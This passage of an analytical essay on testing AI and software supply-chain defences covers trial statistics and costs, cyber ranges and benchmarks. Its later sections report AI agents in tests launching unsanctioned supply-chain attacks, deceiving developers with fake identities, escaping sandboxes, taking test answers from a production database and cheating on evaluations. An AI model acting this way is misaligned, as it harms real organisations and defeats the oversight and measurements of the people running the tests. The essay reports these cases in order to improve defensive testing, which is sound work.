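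The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that determines during a test when to stop. AISI says the tool continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This could save a lot of computing, but anyone who uses it should publish the stopping rule with the result, because the 59-trial calculation assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance.

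Independence is the harder condition. Suppose the engineer takes one malicious pickle and changes its file name 58 times. If the intake routine rejects one, it will reject them all, and she has run one trial, not 59. Real variants usually fall somewhere between identical and unrelated. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the trials come in groups of *m* variants, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then

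equivalent independent trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

A *ρ* of 0 means that one variant's result doesn't help predict another's, and a *ρ* of 1 means that all the variants in a group always give the same result. The table applies the formula to 60 trials without an escape, with ten variants of each of six attacks.

| Correlation within each group | Equivalent independent trials | Highest escape rate consistent with the result |
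|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Even a weak correlation nearly doubles the rate the company can rule out. The engineer can reduce the correlation by varying the entry point, the disguise and the effect, and by asking several people to write attacks without seeing each other's.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that test results support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set. However many trials she runs, the 5% therefore applies only to the attacks in the library, and real attackers don't choose from it. A library written in September 2026 might well have lacked an attack that pointed the build at a lookalike repository, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October. The company should add new attacks after each public incident and keep some secret from the people who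 design the defences.

### What the trials cost

The computing is cheap, at about $1,090 for 472 trials (59 for each of the eight threats). Poisoned data and backdoored weights need a training run for each trial, so at the $9 per run assumed earlier, those 118 trials cost about $1,060. The other 354 need only a build and a restart. At ten minutes each on a machine that costs 50 cents an hour, they add about $30.

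Writing the attacks costs far more. At half a day each, 472 different attacks would take one person 236 working days, or about a year. A small company can't justify that, so it will probably run a few dozen attacks, report the wide margin of error, and claim less. Sharing attacks between companies would help more than cheaper computing would.

### Ranges, simulators, benchmarks and leaderboards

Several existing tests do part of this job. The most elaborate are cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent works through a long attack by itself. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It simulates a fictional research company with three separately administered groups of Windows machines, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

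Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range with automated protection on its machines but no security staff and no AI system that responds to attacks, so the range can't measure how long a defender would take to react. The agent's goal is to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). This tests whether the agent can take over a network, and it could succeed without touching a package, a dataset or a model file.

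Zero Energy also shows that a test environment needs testing. A mistake in its router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. The insurance company could make the same kind of mistake, for example by leaving a marker package in a folder that the build trusts.

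FrontierCyber, from the security lab Irregular, uses real software instead of a simulated company. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. The results measure the model's skill as an attacker. A defender can use them to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, but not to find out whether its own pipeline would withstand an attack.

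Commercial breach-simulation products are closer to the kind of test needed. They repeatedly run harmless versions of known attacks on a company's own network and record which defences blocked or detected them. Most of these attacks involve stolen passwords, malicious emails and movement between machines, so the company would have to write its own attacks on training data and model weights.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring, has done something similar by matching each stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own detection rules. This mapping is a useful template for measuring detection by stage. But a match to a published account of an attack is much weaker evidence of detection than an alert during an exercise.

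Seeded-malware benchmarks mix known bad files with clean ones, as Kellas and colleagues did with their 336 pickle models. They measure both the miss rate and the false-positive rate, which few other tests do. But the tester hands every file directly to the scanner, so the benchmark can't show whether a real pipeline would call the scanner at all. TrojAI's backdoor competition has the same limit. Its best feature is that teams competed on models they had not seen, and other tests should copy this.

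### AI agents as attackers and testers

All of these tests except the cyber ranges and FrontierCyber run prewritten attacks. AI agents can now do some of the improvising that people had to do in the PyTorch demonstration. In Zero Energy, agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

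GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, 59 supply-chain trials would cost about $9,900, which is more than the scripted trials but less than a single outside assessment usually costs. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using such models defensively, to look for mistakes in the institute's own research platform.

The difficulty is that agents with a security task have repeatedly attacked things they had no permission to attack, including real supply chains.

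**Simulations.** AISI measured this behaviour before GPT-6 Astra's release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, as if the model were already deep into a difficult task, so the researchers could study long tasks without running them from the start. Another AI model simulated the computers and websites that GPT-6 Astra tried to use.

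GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside its assignment, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and submitted malicious code to open-source projects.

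AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the public product. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

A clear rule makes the behaviour much less common. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate set of AISI results from OpenAI's system card. The behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. Even at 0.4%, an exercise with 59 independent agent runs would have about a 21% chance of at least one violation.

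An agent that asks for permission to attack may still attack without getting it. GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. An automated test should therefore either pause or plainly refuse when an agent asks to go beyond its instructions.

The problem affects more than one company's models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, they sometimes reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. In other cases they mentioned only practical obstacles, so they might attack if those obstacles were absent.

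**Escapes from real tests.** The investigation followed an incident in July 2026, during an AISI exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. OpenAI says AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but did not say how they could use the internet. AISI later reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

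Anthropic disclosed another case the same month. A misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet, and Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had published on PyPI ran on 15 real systems, though nobody had intended outsiders to install it. A company that makes marker packages should plan for this kind of accident by ensuring that a marker does nothing outside its own environment.

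In the Hugging Face breach, models that had left OpenAI's sealed environment apparently guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and they took them from its production database. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline to run code.

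Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and said that its container images and packages were "verified clean". But an intruder with those credentials might have been able to alter something that thousands of companies download. The Hacker News notes that OpenAI mentions one unknown flaw in the package server while JFrog mentions several, and that the two published accounts of how the agents got into Hugging Face have not been reconciled.

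An agent that looks for the answers can also ruin the measurement. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The collector therefore has to be on a machine that the agent can't reach, or the agent might send it the message that counts as a success.

Criminals have the same kind of tool. ARTEX is an AI agent system for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Its developer released it as open source in late July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

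An attack on model users on 24 November used malware built by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by JFrog, describes a fake Llama model containing a program that stole credentials and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The program was in Python files and two pickle files, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was built and published the agent's own API key and database password.

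Five hours later, the same account published a different model with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims. Nobody has identified the person who was directing the agent.

This case is partly reassuring because the attack was clumsy and brief. PyTorch's default loader would have blocked the pickles, and refusing "trust_remote_code" would have blocked the Python files. But a defender who tested only pickle scanning would have passed an exercise based on the first model and missed the second one the same afternoon. A tester could also easily repeat the agent's mistake, since anyone who tries out a marker on an ordinary work computer could publish real keys.

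ARTEX is also directly relevant to the insurance company's gateway. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's finding that ARTEX agents searched for exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM gateways, and used stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the next searches. Some targets in the agents' records may not have been breached. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites an FBI alert that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill can use the system.

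Counts of ARTEX installations may overstate malicious use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes about 1,500 "malicious instances". The security firm Censys found 1,465 exposed control panels, but only 155 of those machines were also running a tool common in attacks. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers.

The cases strengthen the argument for automation because attackers can now produce and vary attacks faster than a yearly audit can examine them. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and anyone can run those without a provider's safeguards. The cases also strengthen the argument for containment, because several of the worst incidents began as tests.

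The insurance company can get much of the benefit by having an agent write the attacks and an ordinary program run them. The agent has no network access and works from a description of the pipeline. A person reviews its attacks, replaces any harmful action with a marker, and adds them to the library. The program can't adapt when an attack fails, as an agent could, but it can repeat the same attacks, so the company can measure whether a repair worked. The company should not run live agents until it has tried to break out of its own test environment. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can escape from containers, could supply some of the attempts.

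### The research still needed

A shared library of harmless attacks would help most companies soonest. It should contain marked packages, model files, templates, datasets and build jobs, each with a clean version and a statement of the correct result. Scanner makers might learn to detect the markers instead of the attacks. The library would succeed if two organisations ran it separately on the same reference pipeline and agreed on at least 95% of the results, and if scanners did about as well on a secret part of it as on the public part.

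Backdoor research needs more realistic targets, since most of the best detection figures come from backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. People who don't build detectors should make the test models, using triggers such as dates, topics and conversation length, and effects such as a hidden tool call. A reasonable goal would be a detector that catches 80% of these models and flags none of 299 clean models from varied families, which would put its false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Such a detector wouldn't contradict the undetectability theorems, because it could miss some backdoors and still be useful.

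It is unclear whether small training runs predict large ones, because the effect of model size varied between the poisoning experiments by Souly, Hu, Graf and their colleagues. Researchers could settle this by publishing predictions before the large runs begin. If tests on models with about 1 billion parameters predicted the success rate of several kinds of poison at 13 billion to within ten percentage points, a developer could justify testing the small model alone. If the predictions failed for only one kind, developers could limit the large tests to that kind.

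Outside testers usually get limited access, information and time, and giving them more creates a security risk. No one has measured how much extra access would improve supply-chain testing. A developer could do so by planting 20 harmless faults in a copy of its pipeline and inviting several teams to find them. Some teams would get only the finished model, some would also get the build records, and some would get both of those and the training data. If the teams with more access found many more faults, and none of the shared material leaked, customers and regulators would have good grounds to ask for that level of access. The developer would have a fair argument for refusing it if those teams found no more faults than the others.

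Finally, testers need a safe way to involve public registries and hubs, and to report accidents. Hugging Face disclosed its July breach without knowing whose models were responsible, and a victim that can't identify the tester can't ask them to stop. Test agents could carry an identifying label in their network requests, linked to a contact who is always on duty. In a successful trial, organisations that received unexpected test traffic would identify the tester and reach that contact within an hour. The registries could also offer a closed copy of their upload and scanning systems. This copy would be a success if, over a year, outside testers submitted several hundred markers, none reached an ordinary user, and the registry published its escape rate.
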